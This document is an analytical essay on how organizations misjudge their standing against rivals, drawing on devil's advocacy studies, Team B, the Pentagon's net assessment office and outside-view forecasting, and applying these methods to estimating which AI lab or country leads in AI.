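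In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger and colleagues gave a business case to small groups of MBA students. Some groups worked toward a consensus. In others, half the members drew up recommendations and the other half either criticized them or wrote a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. Judges rated the recommendations from both kinds of conflict more highly than those from the consensus groups. Writing a counter-plan also brought out better assumptions than criticism did, which is a point in favor of rival estimates. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with each other. Schweiger and colleagues repeated the comparison with middle and upper-middle managers in 1989, and conflict again produced better-rated decisions.

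But it matters whether the critic believes the objection. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a person who held a minority view with people told to argue for one. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of three versions of the assigned role. This seems to support the managers who told Colby's staff that colleagues would discount a critic who was playing a role.

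A devil's advocate can backfire. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), cite academic studies in which the technique sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. People who have answered an objection to their own satisfaction may feel they have dealt with the other side. This doesn't contradict the favorable results, because a group can improve its recommendation in response to criticism and still become too sure of it.

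In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart takes a more favorable view. He reviewed research on 12 techniques used in intelligence analysis, drawing on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis.

Schwenk, Schweiger and Nemeth studied the quality of predictions, recommendations and solutions. They didn't ask people to rank themselves against a competitor, so their results support devil's advocacy as a way to improve a plan but provide little evidence about whether it corrects overplacement.

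### Team B's estimate of Soviet forces

In the mid-1970s, several members of the US president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought that official estimates understated Soviet strength. They had some grounds, because from 1963 to 1968 the agencies repeatedly forecast too few Soviet intercontinental missiles, as former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff explains in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The board proposed that outsiders examine the same evidence as the government's analysts and see whether it supported a different conclusion. CIA director William Colby put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

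The exercise had three outside teams. Two examined technical questions, missile accuracy and air defense, and had substantive discussions with the government's analysts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called their work constructive in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

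The organizers deliberately chose that team from critics who already believed Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested. The Senate committee concluded that this choice decided the outcome in advance. The intelligence agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents, and someone leaked a one-sided account of the secret dispute to the press.

Later evidence contradicted several of Team B's judgments. The team expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The team also overrated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and forecast a mobile missile-defense system that never appeared. It denied that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces, but Garthoff notes that Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and would not raise it again for nine years.

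Some of these errors came from bad reasoning, which more data wouldn't have fixed. Team B had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and it treated that absence as ominous. Anyone who reasons like that will never find out that a rival is behind. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described another case, in which the head of Air Force intelligence, who briefed Team B, had identified a Soviet site as a test center for particle-beam weapons, but Soviet engineers were using it to test nuclear-powered rocket engines.

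Garthoff isn't a neutral judge, since he had worked on the arms-control talks that some of Team B's backers wanted to abandon, but the number of bombers doesn't depend on his politics. Staff serving the whole intelligence community were more generous to Team B in a draft review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). They complained that Team B hadn't documented its view of Soviet aims, but after going through the estimates back to 1960, they agreed that analysts had been mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival wants what you would want in its place. American leaders were satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, so the analysts had expected Soviet leaders to be satisfied with rough parity.

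The reviewers also examined comparisons of US and Soviet strength in several recent estimates. Only about half of these comparisons had reasonable analysis behind them. Team B was much better at finding faults in the official estimate than at writing a replacement. An organization persuaded by a criticism of its judgment should be careful not to adopt the critic's figure as well.

People still disagree about how much the exercise changed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small. He accepts that it made some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious, but he attributes later shifts in weapons estimates toward Team B's position to new evidence. The Senate committee likewise rejected a press report that Team B had completely reversed the official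 estimate. Garthoff and the committee's staff both worked from the estimates themselves, so their account is more convincing.

### Challenge that runs only one way

Team B's errors all made the rival look stronger. A critic who always errs in that direction will sometimes be more accurate than the official estimate, as US Air Force intelligence was in the 1960s. In December 1960 the Air Force forecast up to 950 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1964. The official estimate six months later was up to 400, and the actual number, according to Garthoff, was about 209. In 1964 the Air Force forecast 600 to 900 missiles by mid-1970, while the official estimate was 400 to 700. There were 1,371, so the Air Force was closer. Its forecast was higher than the official estimate both times, and it did better the second time only because the other agencies had begun to guess too low.

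A lab that thinks it is six months ahead runs the same risk. If its true lead is seven months, and a red team that always argues that the rival is stronger than the lab thinks persuades it to lower its estimate to two, the lab's error grows from one month to five.

In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended that agencies set up groups to argue against their conclusions, but warned that these groups shouldn't always take the harder line. The agencies had recently concluded that Iraq had weapons programs it didn't have, and a group that took the harder line, as Team B did, would probably have made that mistake worse.

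A lab could guard against this by having one group argue that the rival is stronger than it looks and another argue that it is weaker. Each group should estimate the gap in months, so that the lab can compare both estimates with later test results. If both groups can make a good case, the lab's evidence doesn't support a precise figure. Staffing each group with people who already lean its way would help, given Nemeth's finding about sincere dissent. Team B's members were sincere, but nobody equally committed argued the opposite case.

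### How little the agencies have checked

US intelligence agencies now teach devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B exercises as "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to expose bias. When RAND researchers conducted interviews in 2014, none of the agencies they asked about routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The agencies graded samples of their reports for quality but did not try to assess their accuracy.

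In a small sample, Artner and colleagues found techniques of this kind in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, and 8 of 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The papers that used them generally considered a wider range of outcomes. That may be useful, but it doesn't mean the papers were right more often, and the analysts who chose to use a technique may already have been more open-minded.

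One of the CIA papers set out a Team A/Team B debate about a country's political future. Readers couldn't tell whether the analysts really disagreed or had just taken sides for the exercise. The paper also didn't list events that would show which team was right, so it would have been hard to learn much from it later.

The few earlier experiments that Artner and colleagues found gave mixed results. In a 2000 study, a structured way of testing hypotheses markedly improved the accuracy of military intelligence analysts in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004, researchers at the Mitre Corporation tested a method in which people list all plausible explanations and look for evidence against each. The method made people less likely to favor evidence for their existing view, but only if they had never worked in intelligence.

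In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts often blame a lack of time, and Gerber lists time pressure among the reasons that red teams declined. But the analysts in Coulthart's survey who were under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use the techniques. Those with training in analysis were more likely to use them, as were those who thought them worthwhile. This is a correlation from a single agency, and keen analysts may seek out training. If the pattern holds for military planners too, the Army may have done more harm to red teaming by closing its school than tight deadlines did.

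## Net assessment offices

Team B argued about the Soviet Union, but a country's relative strength also depends on its own forces and how they would fare against the other side's. A net assessment analyzes both sides together. "Net" is used as in "net profit", the amount left after subtracting one thing from another.

The Pentagon had a net assessment office from 1973. Its director had to compare the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of US military capabilities with those of other countries, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials*. Relative standing was the office's official subject, while premortems and red teams may or may not address it.

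### How an assessor makes the comparison

An intelligence estimate usually describes only the rival. The CIA studies foreign forces, and its analysts don't know US war plans or the condition of US units in as much detail as the Pentagon does. This division of labor can hide large errors. In the early 1960s, US officials credited the Soviet army with 175 divisions, and the Soviet figures alone gave little reason to doubt that count. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith describe how analysts noticed that this army had only about twice as many soldiers as the US Army, which could fill about 16 divisions. Soviet divisions therefore had to be much smaller than American ones, or exist largely on paper, and both turned out to be true.

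A net assessor starts by choosing which competition to study. "The United States against the Soviet Union" is too broad, because one side can be ahead at sea and behind on land. The assessor then compares the two sides' forces, costs and doctrine (how each plans to fight), and how each of these is changing. The comparison covers a long period, and Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* describes classified studies of threats and opportunities 20 to 30 years ahead.

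A net assessment next covers the asymmetries, where the two sides differ in kind. The Soviet Union had an enormous border and a memory of the German surprise attack of 1941, and it spent heavily on interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. The United States spent much less on air defense. Andrew Marshall, the office's first director, argued that this was a reason to keep building bombers. Even if few would get through, they pushed the Soviet Union to spend money on defenses that couldn't threaten American territory, an effect that a count of each side's bombers would not show.

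The assessor also has to work out how the rival sees the balance. Marshall wrote in 1982 that analysts should try to reproduce the calculation Soviet planners would make, using the wars they thought likely and the planners' own measures of success. Changing a few assumptions about missile accuracy in the usual American calculation wasn't enough, he wrote. The rival's view matters for deterrence because a rival acts on its own view of the balance even if that view is wrong. Reproducing the rival's calculation also directly addresses mirror-imaging, the fault that reviewers found in the official estimates after Team B.

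In principle, a net assessment diagnoses where each side is strong, weak or uncertain and leaves the choice of policy to the secretary of defense. An analyst who has recommended a new bomber has a reason to find that the balance requires one. Marshall's office didn't always follow this rule, as the argument about bombers suggests. In an April 2025 commentary, RSIS calls the method "diagnostic" but also credits the office with advocating Air-Sea Battle, a concept for fighting in the western Pacific.

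Unlike a premortem, net assessment doesn't push confidence in a particular direction. An honest comparison can just as well show that one's own side is further ahead than it thought. The method also makes analysts study the rival as closely as their own side, which matters because Moore and Healy's students made their largest errors when judging others.

### Marshall's office

Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment from November 1973 until January 2015. According to CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), the office grew out of an agreement between Henry Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger. It had about a dozen staff and spent roughly $20 million a year on research. It sent its findings directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that departments could not block or water down the ones that embarrassed them.

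This solves the problem Gerber met at Central Command, where planners could keep a red team's doubts from the commander. But it also makes the office depend heavily on one reader, the secretary of defense. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reports that the office's influence often rested on the secretary's priorities and relationship with the director, and that Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s.

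### The Soviet military burden

Marshall's admirers often cite his view of the Soviet economy, and this is one of the few cases that outsiders can partly check.

In the early 1970s, the CIA thought the Soviet Union spent 6% to 8% of its national output on defense. Marshall and Schlesinger believed the true share was much higher. In 1976, after getting new information about what Soviet weapons cost to make, the CIA raised its estimate to between 11% and 13%, and by the mid-1980s it was using 15% to 17%. Marshall still thought this was too low. He put the share at about 20% to more than 30%, depending on whether he included spending such as support for Soviet allies.

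Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote in his memoirs that the true share was 20%, which is above the CIA's last range and at the bottom of Marshall's. The figure is imprecise because planners set Soviet prices, and a tank's official price could be far from what it cost the economy. Other former officials have given very different figures. Still, the CIA's estimate moved toward Marshall's twice as evidence came in, which supports his estimate better than the word of people who worked for him.

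Marshall also argued that the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA estimated. That would make the military burden higher, because the burden is military spending divided by national output. If a country spends 12 on defense and is thought to produce 100, its burden appears to be 12%, but if it really produces only 70, the burden is 17%. The CIA put the Soviet economy at more than half the size of the American one. The economic historian Angus Maddison's later reconstruction puts it at about 40% in 1980, so Marshall seems to have been right about the direction of the error here too.

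In 1976 the CIA nearly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defense burden because it found that Soviet tanks and missiles cost more than it had assumed, not because it had found more of them. This meant that Soviet industry was less efficient than the agency had thought and that the Soviet Union would find it harder to keep up the pace. Some people misread the higher estimate as proof of a bigger Soviet threat, and Team B was warning that year that the economy wasn't holding Soviet forces back. Analysts had to include costs to see that the Soviet Union's long-term position was worse than they had thought, because a comparison of forces alone would have shown no change in the balance.

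So the office probably improved one important judgment. It is harder to say how much credit it deserves, because the CIA revised its figures in response to new information and might have done so without pressure from Marshall.

### Foresight about China

The other success that defenders cite is the office's assessment of China. CNAS says that in the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a cooperative member of the international order, the office concluded that China's leaders meant to build the capabilities to overturn that order. China has since built a much stronger military, but this doesn't establish whether its leaders already had that intention in the 1990s.

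An earlier forecast is easier to check because it was public. In 1988, a commission advising the Pentagon published *Discriminate Deterrence*, drawing on a working group that Marshall led with the economist Charles Wolf. The report predicted that China would have the second- or third-largest economy in the world by 2010. This was correct, as China overtook Japan to become second that year. But the report also assumed that the Soviet Union, which collapsed three years after publication, would still be the main adversary to plan against.

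That mixture is about what one would expect from a good analyst of slow trends. Economic growth over two decades depends on things an assessor can study, such as investment and the size of the workforce, but a political collapse can come in a few months. Marshall had seen that the Soviet economy was doing badly and still didn't plan for the state to disappear. An AI lab that compares trends in chips and staff could likewise get the next few years roughly right but miss a new training method that makes those trends irrelevant.

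### What the critics said

RSIS puts the office's budget at $10 million to $20 million a year. After the office closed, Senator Chuck Grassley, its most persistent critic, said the closure would save over $20 million a year, according to Fox News. Cost is a weak objection for a department that spends more than $800 billion a year, because improving even one decision about a major weapon would be worth many times what the office cost.

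But nobody can show that it did. Its studies were classified and written for a few senior officials. No public record compares its forecasts with what happened, so its reputation rests on successes picked out by former colleagues and admirers. Secrecy explains part of this, but the office could still have kept a private list of dated predictions for someone inside the Pentagon to score. The intelligence agencies could have done the same with their structured techniques.

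It isn't clear how many net assessments the office produced in its later years. In February 2025, Grassley wrote to the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the office was not performing its mission. Breaking Defense reported that Grassley asked for information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the past decade. An office set up to compare countries can easily end up commissioning interesting studies on other subjects, especially when it spends most of its money on outside researchers and few people see the results.

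The office was also caught up in a political dispute over Republican claims that it had played a part in the investigation of Donald Trump's ties to Russia. The RSIS commentary concludes that politics at least partly drove the closure. The dispute has no bearing on whether the office's assessments were accurate, but it shows how vulnerable such an office can be. Because it tells leaders unwelcome things in secret, it has few outside defenders who can point to its work.

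### Closed, then partly restored

On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's "disestablishment". His memo reassigned the civilian staff, sent military staff back to their services and ended the office's research contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

In October 2025, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. Yet the Historical Office's list of senior Pentagon positions, current as of August 2026, has Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". According to the list, Hegseth abolished both the office and the post of director on March 13, 2025, which was also the last day as director for James Baker, Marshall's successor. The list names no director after Baker.

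Both accounts can be right. The list covers senior positions and, by its own description, isn't comprehensive, so it might omit a smaller office under a more junior head. In that case the United States still has people doing net assessment, but has lost the director whose role as a principal adviser to the secretary got unwelcome findings past the bureaucracy. A downgraded office could write equally good assessments but have much less effect.

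### Britain's office

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up its own version, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, in 2022. The name suggests a broader job than Marshall's, and the office was meant to bring together net assessment, war games, red teaming and outside academic research. Its first director was Rob Johnson, a historian of war from Oxford.

Combining the two jobs lets the assessors give the red team a better estimate of the rival's strength to start from, and lets the red team attack the assessors' assumptions before the minister sees the result. The danger is that one director is then responsible for both the assessment and the criticism of it.

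In 2024, after leaving the post, Johnson told the Financial Times that Britain was not prepared to fight and win a conflict of any scale and would soon run out of ammunition in a large one. This was an unusually blunt judgment of his own side, of a kind that an estimate about Russia would not contain. But he was speaking for himself, and the interview is not evidence of what the office told ministers or whether they listened.

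### Competitor analysis in companies

Many large companies have staff who study competitors. The best-known method, from Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy* (1980), resembles Marshall's. The analyst looks at a competitor's goals, current strategy, capabilities, and assumptions about itself and the industry. Porter pointed out that false assumptions give competitors blind spots, which a company can exploit.

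In *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* (1991), Edward Zajac and Max Bazerman argued that a company analyzing its competitors has blind spots of its own, above all a failure to think through what those competitors will decide. They used this to explain why industries build too many factories, why so many new businesses fail and why companies pay too much for acquisitions. In each case, a manager overlooks that others are considering the same opportunity, or that they know something about it that the manager doesn't.

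Their article is a theoretical argument and doesn't test competitor-analysis units. But a problem that Bazerman had studied earlier with William Samuelson shows the mistake. You have to decide what to bid for a company that is worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely. The owner knows the value and you don't. Whatever it is, the company is worth 50% more to you.

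Most of the business students who tried this bid between $50 and $75. The reasoning is that the company is worth $50 on average to the owner and $75 to the buyer, so a price in between suits everyone. But the owner accepts a bid of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less. Given that the owner accepts, its average value is $30 to the owner and $45 to you, and you lose $15. The same happens at any price:

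average profit = 1.5 × (bid ÷ 2) − bid = −0.25 × bid

The best bid is therefore zero. The students could all do this arithmetic, but they didn't consider what they could infer from the owner's decision. A lab makes a similar mistake if it judges a rival by its released models without asking why the rival released those and kept others back.

Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson, in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), studied owners of ships that carry dry cargo such as coal and grain. When earnings were high, owners ordered many more ships. The new ships arrived together a couple of years later, earnings fell, and the owners' returns were poor. Greenwood and Hanson's model fits these cycles best if owners expect high earnings to last longer than they do and underestimate how many ships their competitors will order. Owners had money at stake and decades of earlier cycles to learn from,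 so experience alone doesn't correct the problem.

Sumantra Ghoshal and Eleanor Westney's *Organizing Competitor Analysis Systems* (1991) examines how three large companies used their units for studying competitors. One use was planning. Another was legitimation, in which managers cite information about competitors to win support for something they already want to do. A unit used this way will be popular and may leave the company's view of its standing as inflated as before. Studies of this kind record how people use the analysis, not whether the company's estimates of its competitors become more accurate.

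### Comparing the United States and China in AI

A net assessor would refuse to say who is ahead in AI until someone had defined the competition. The United States and China have different strengths, and the scores of their best models measure only some of these.

The United States leads in AI models, with American companies at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. American companies also design the most powerful AI chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. But most of those chips are made in Taiwan, just off the Chinese coast, so the American lead in chips is large but fragile.

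China has the advantage in energy, generating more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Talent is harder to compare. The think tank MacroPolo counted authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47% of the top researchers had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The American lead in talent therefore depends partly on Chinese researchers wanting to come and being allowed to stay, and it may have changed considerably since 2022.

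Comparisons of adoption, meaning how widely people and companies use AI, depend most on what is counted. Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. That suggests a Chinese advantage in using AI for manufacturing, but an industrial robot may not contain AI, and a count of office workers using chatbots could give a different result.

The table scores each item from +3 (the United States is far ahead) to −3 (China is far ahead) and weights it by how much it matters for each of three questions. The scores and weights are rough judgments made for illustration.

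| | US lead | Who will have the best model next year? | All items equal | Whose economy will gain more over ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | +2 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Chips | +3 | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Energy | −3 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Talent | +1 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Adoption | −1 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| **Weighted result** | | **+1.7** | **+0.4** | **−0.4** |

The same scores can put the United States well ahead, slightly ahead or slightly behind, depending on the weights. Equal weights give it a slight lead, which disappears if China's lead in adoption is scored −3 instead of −1.

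Two governments could therefore each conclude that they were winning while agreeing on all the facts. American officials might give most weight to the best model. Chinese officials might give more weight to adoption, since their government's "AI Plus" policy sets ambitious targets for spreading AI through the economy. Adding up opponents' estimates of their own chances exposes overconfidence only if they mean the same thing by winning. This is a practical reason for Marshall's rule about reproducing the rival's own calculation. An American assessor who used only American weights would expect Chinese leaders to feel behind, and might be surprised when they acted as if they weren't.

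A weighted average has a worse fault, which is that it lets a strength in one row make up for a weakness in another. Chips and electricity don't work like that, because a data center needs both. The computing power a country can run is limited by whichever is scarcer:

usable computing = the smaller of (what its chips could use, what its power supply can run)

Suppose the United States has enough AI chips to use 10 gigawatts but can power only 8, while China has chips for 3 gigawatts and could power 20. The United States can then run 8 gigawatts of computing and China 3. China's surplus electricity adds nothing for now, so a score of −3 overstates China's position. But each extra chip China gets is immediately useful, while extra chips in the United States would sit idle until someone built more power plants. An adviser to the American government would worry less about making chips and more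 about connecting data centers to the grid.

Trends matter as much as current figures. If, again using invented numbers, American power for AI grows 15% a year and China's supply of equally efficient chips grows 40% a year, China catches up in about five years. If its chip supply grows 60% a year, it catches up in about three. An assessor can therefore estimate today's gap fairly well and still be wrong by two years about when it closes, because the growth of China's chip supply depends on export controls, smuggling and the progress of Chinese factories. A good assessor would give the range and explain what would narrow it.

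For an AI lab the table would have different rows, perhaps computing power, staff, data, money and customers, but the first step would be the same. A lab that says it is "ahead" should have to say at what, and it should choose the weights before it sees the scores. Otherwise managers will be tempted to give the most weight to whatever their lab does best.

### Who has to make the comparison now

The director of net assessment had a standing duty to compare American military capabilities with those of other countries, which would have included military AI. The post has been abolished, and no other official has clearly inherited the duty.

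The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a temporary Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how advanced AI will develop and plan how the Pentagon will use and govern it. It must also study where adversaries are heading, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (DefenseScoop, 2025). These are the two halves of a net assessment, but the act doesn't plainly require the committee to combine them and judge who is ahead.

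Its chances of doing so are modest. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. Its members are senior officials with full-time jobs, who may hand the work to subordinates. As of June 30, 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set the committee up by the April 1 deadline, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Marshall had four decades to learn how the Soviet Union and China thought, while the committee expires at the end of 2027.

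The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, comes closer to having a continuing duty. In June 2025 the department told it to assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition in AI. Because this assignment came from the department rather than a law, a later secretary could drop it. The center's strength is testing models, but filling in the other rows of the comparison takes people who know about power grids, chip factories and military doctrine.

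There are proposals for something more permanent. One, listed by With Honor (2026) among Senate submissions for the fiscal 2027 act, would add progress toward artificial general intelligence to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create a permanent cell under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to monitor AI progress in China and other adversaries. The cell would produce classified assessments of their military AI at least once a year and have access to reporting from the CIA and other agencies.

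Both proposals would mostly yield intelligence estimates, because they call for analysis of China's capabilities but not of American ones. Harrigan's cell would also have to recommend countermeasures and strategies to keep the United States in the lead. That mixes diagnosis with prescription and gives its staff a reason to find threats that need countermeasures. The amendment would also have the cell keep a database of Chinese military AI programs with estimated dates for their capabilities. This would have been useful to Marshall's office, since someone could count each year how many of the dates were right.

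## Outside-view forecasting of who will lead

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. As he recalls in McKinsey Quarterly, the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had taken. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew this when he wrote down his own estimate, but it was as short as everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

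In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blame forecasts like the team's first one on the inside view, in which people treat their problem as unique and work from the details of their plan. An outside view starts from the outcomes of a reference class, a set of similar cases.

The managers of an AI lab know their own next model in detail but can only guess at their rivals'. Forecasting from this inside view therefore makes them prone to reference-group neglect, the failure to consider who else is competing. The outside view partly corrects for this because it uses the rate at which past leaders kept first place, which reflects any losses to a rival's surprise release.

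### The five steps

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report paid for by the Pentagon's research agency, set out a procedure:

1. Choose a reference class for the case.
2. Find out how outcomes in that class vary, including the average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict outcomes.
5. Move the estimate toward the class average accordingly.

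The last step uses a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. An r of 0 means past estimates were worthless, so the forecaster should use the class average, while an r of 1 means they were perfect, so the current estimate needs no adjustment.

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. Few publishers know their r, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the publisher could pick the better seller from two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a rough r of 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

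People need this correction because they match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of others predicts sales in the top 5%, as if only the manuscript affected sales. The procedure also addresses overprecision. Under standard assumptions, the range around a forecast should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. With an r of 0.4, that is 92% as wide, so a moderately good forecaster can justify only a slightly narrower range.

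Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedure.

### A forecast for the next Grok

Elon Musk's prediction in August 2026 that Grok 4.7 would exceed all current models is a convenient example. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raw scores on the index make a poor reference class because all the labs' scores keep rising. For problems like this, Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the units, such as by forecasting the percentage by which a project would exceed its budget, which can be compared across projects that have little else in common. For AI models, the equivalent is the gap to the best model at the time of release.

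Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 Beta and Grok 4.5 came out between April 2025 and July 2026. They trailed the best model by 5.6, 0.6, 4.1, 9.4 and 8.6 points, an average of about 5.7. Suppose that Musk's prediction meant a lead of one point, and that his company could tell which of two planned models would do better 75% of the time, for an r of 0.5. Then:

corrected gap = −5.7 + 0.5 × (1 + 5.7) = −2.35

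The corrected forecast puts Grok 4.7 a little over two points behind. The earlier gaps spanned almost nine points, so the range around this forecast should span nearly eight, from about six points behind to one and a half ahead. Five cases are too few to estimate that range precisely, but first place was possible, though unlikely. By mid-September, Musk himself ranked Grok 4.7 below one of Anthropic's models.

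His company could object that its old models are a bad guide because it now has more chips and Grok 4.6 had just come within two points of the top score on another index. This may be true, and the procedure accounts for it by including such facts in the intuitive estimate. The company only has to accept that it had similar reasons for optimism before its earlier releases.

A lab can easily choose the wrong reference class. From January 2025 to early August 2026, 11 models took first place on Epoch AI's index, beating the previous best by an average of 1.8 points. A lab that used these 11 models as its reference class would be assuming that its own model will take first place, which most new models don't.

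### How often the leader keeps its lead

The table shows each time a different company took first place on the index over the same period. OpenAI led at the start of 2025.

| Date | New leader | Margin over the previous best | How long the company stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 days |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 2.4 | 7 months |
| November 18, 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 days |
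| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 6 months |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | Still first on August 1 |

Individual models lose first place much faster than companies do. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model held first place for about seven weeks. But six of the 11 models that took first place in 2025 and 2026 came from the company that already held it.

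A forecaster can get a base rate by noting which company was first on the first day of each month from January 2025 and checking whether it was still first three and six months later.

| | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Same company is first | 11 of 17 (65%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Same company was first the whole time | 7 of 17 (41%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The rate hardly drops between three and six months because OpenAI lost first place twice and soon won it back.

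These figures are less reliable than they look because the periods overlap and first place changed companies only five times. OpenAI also accounts for all nine of the successes at six months, while Google led at the start of two periods and had lost first place by the end of both. The 64% therefore reflects OpenAI's record more than a general tendency for leaders to stay first. Still, the rate doesn't depend much on the starting date. When the count starts in April 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the company in first place was also first six months later in 21 of 35 cases, or 60%.

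Some apparent changes in who leads may not be real. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, but its 90% ranges for the two models are each about six points wide and overlap almost completely.

### Correcting a 70% forecast

If a developer is 70% confident that it will lead in six months, the correction to that forecast depends on where the developer stands now and what it means by leading.

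If it already leads, the class average is 64%, and with an r of 0.5 the corrected figure is 67%. If it means it will stay first continuously, the class average is only 7%.

If a company trails, the right reference class is companies that were trying to catch up. In 5 of the 14 cases, a company other than the original leader was first after six months. Dividing that 36% chance equally among three serious challengers gives each about a 12% chance.

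| What the developer is 70% sure of | Base rate | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It leads and will be first in six months | 64% | 67% |
| It leads and will stay first throughout | 7% | 39% |
| It trails and will be first in six months | 12% | 41% |

Taking the outside view barely changes the leader's confidence that it will be first in six months, but the challenger goes from thinking it will probably lead to thinking it probably won't. Unlike a premortem, the outside view can also raise confidence. A leader who said 50% would raise its estimate to 57%.

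Kahneman and Tversky designed the formula for quantities such as sales, not for probabilities. A stated probability may already allow for uncertainty, in which case moving it toward the average corrects it twice. For probabilities, the multiplier should be the number of points the actual frequency rises for each one-point rise in the stated probability. If a developer's forecasts have been perfectly calibrated, the multiplier is 1 and they need no correction, even though the correlation between the forecasts and single yes-or-no outcomes is well below 1. Almost no developer has enough scored forecasts to calculate the multiplier, so the 0.5 used here is a guess, and the last two corrected figures depend heavily on it.

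### Investors and infrastructure budgets

The best-known business test involved private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell later at a profit. In McKinsey's account, a group of them forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path step by step, and their median forecast was about 50%. They then listed similar investments with their returns, and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the closest matches.

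McKinsey's account compares the forecast with other investments, not with what this one finally earned. It shows a large gap between the inside and outside views, but the investors may have had good reasons for some of that gap. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity decisions and concluded that a reference class performs better than a few analogies the investor happens to know. They also tested forecasts of film revenues and favored a method that gives more weight to the past films most like the new one. Weighting cases by similarity is a sensible answer to the argument over which ones belong in the class. For example, a lab could count every change of leader since 2023 but give more weight to recent ones.

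Governments have used the outside view most in budgeting for large projects. In the data used in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006), rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned. In 2004, planners for a tram line in Edinburgh added a quarter to their base estimate of £255 million for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants who compared the line with earlier rail projects found that the city would need £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

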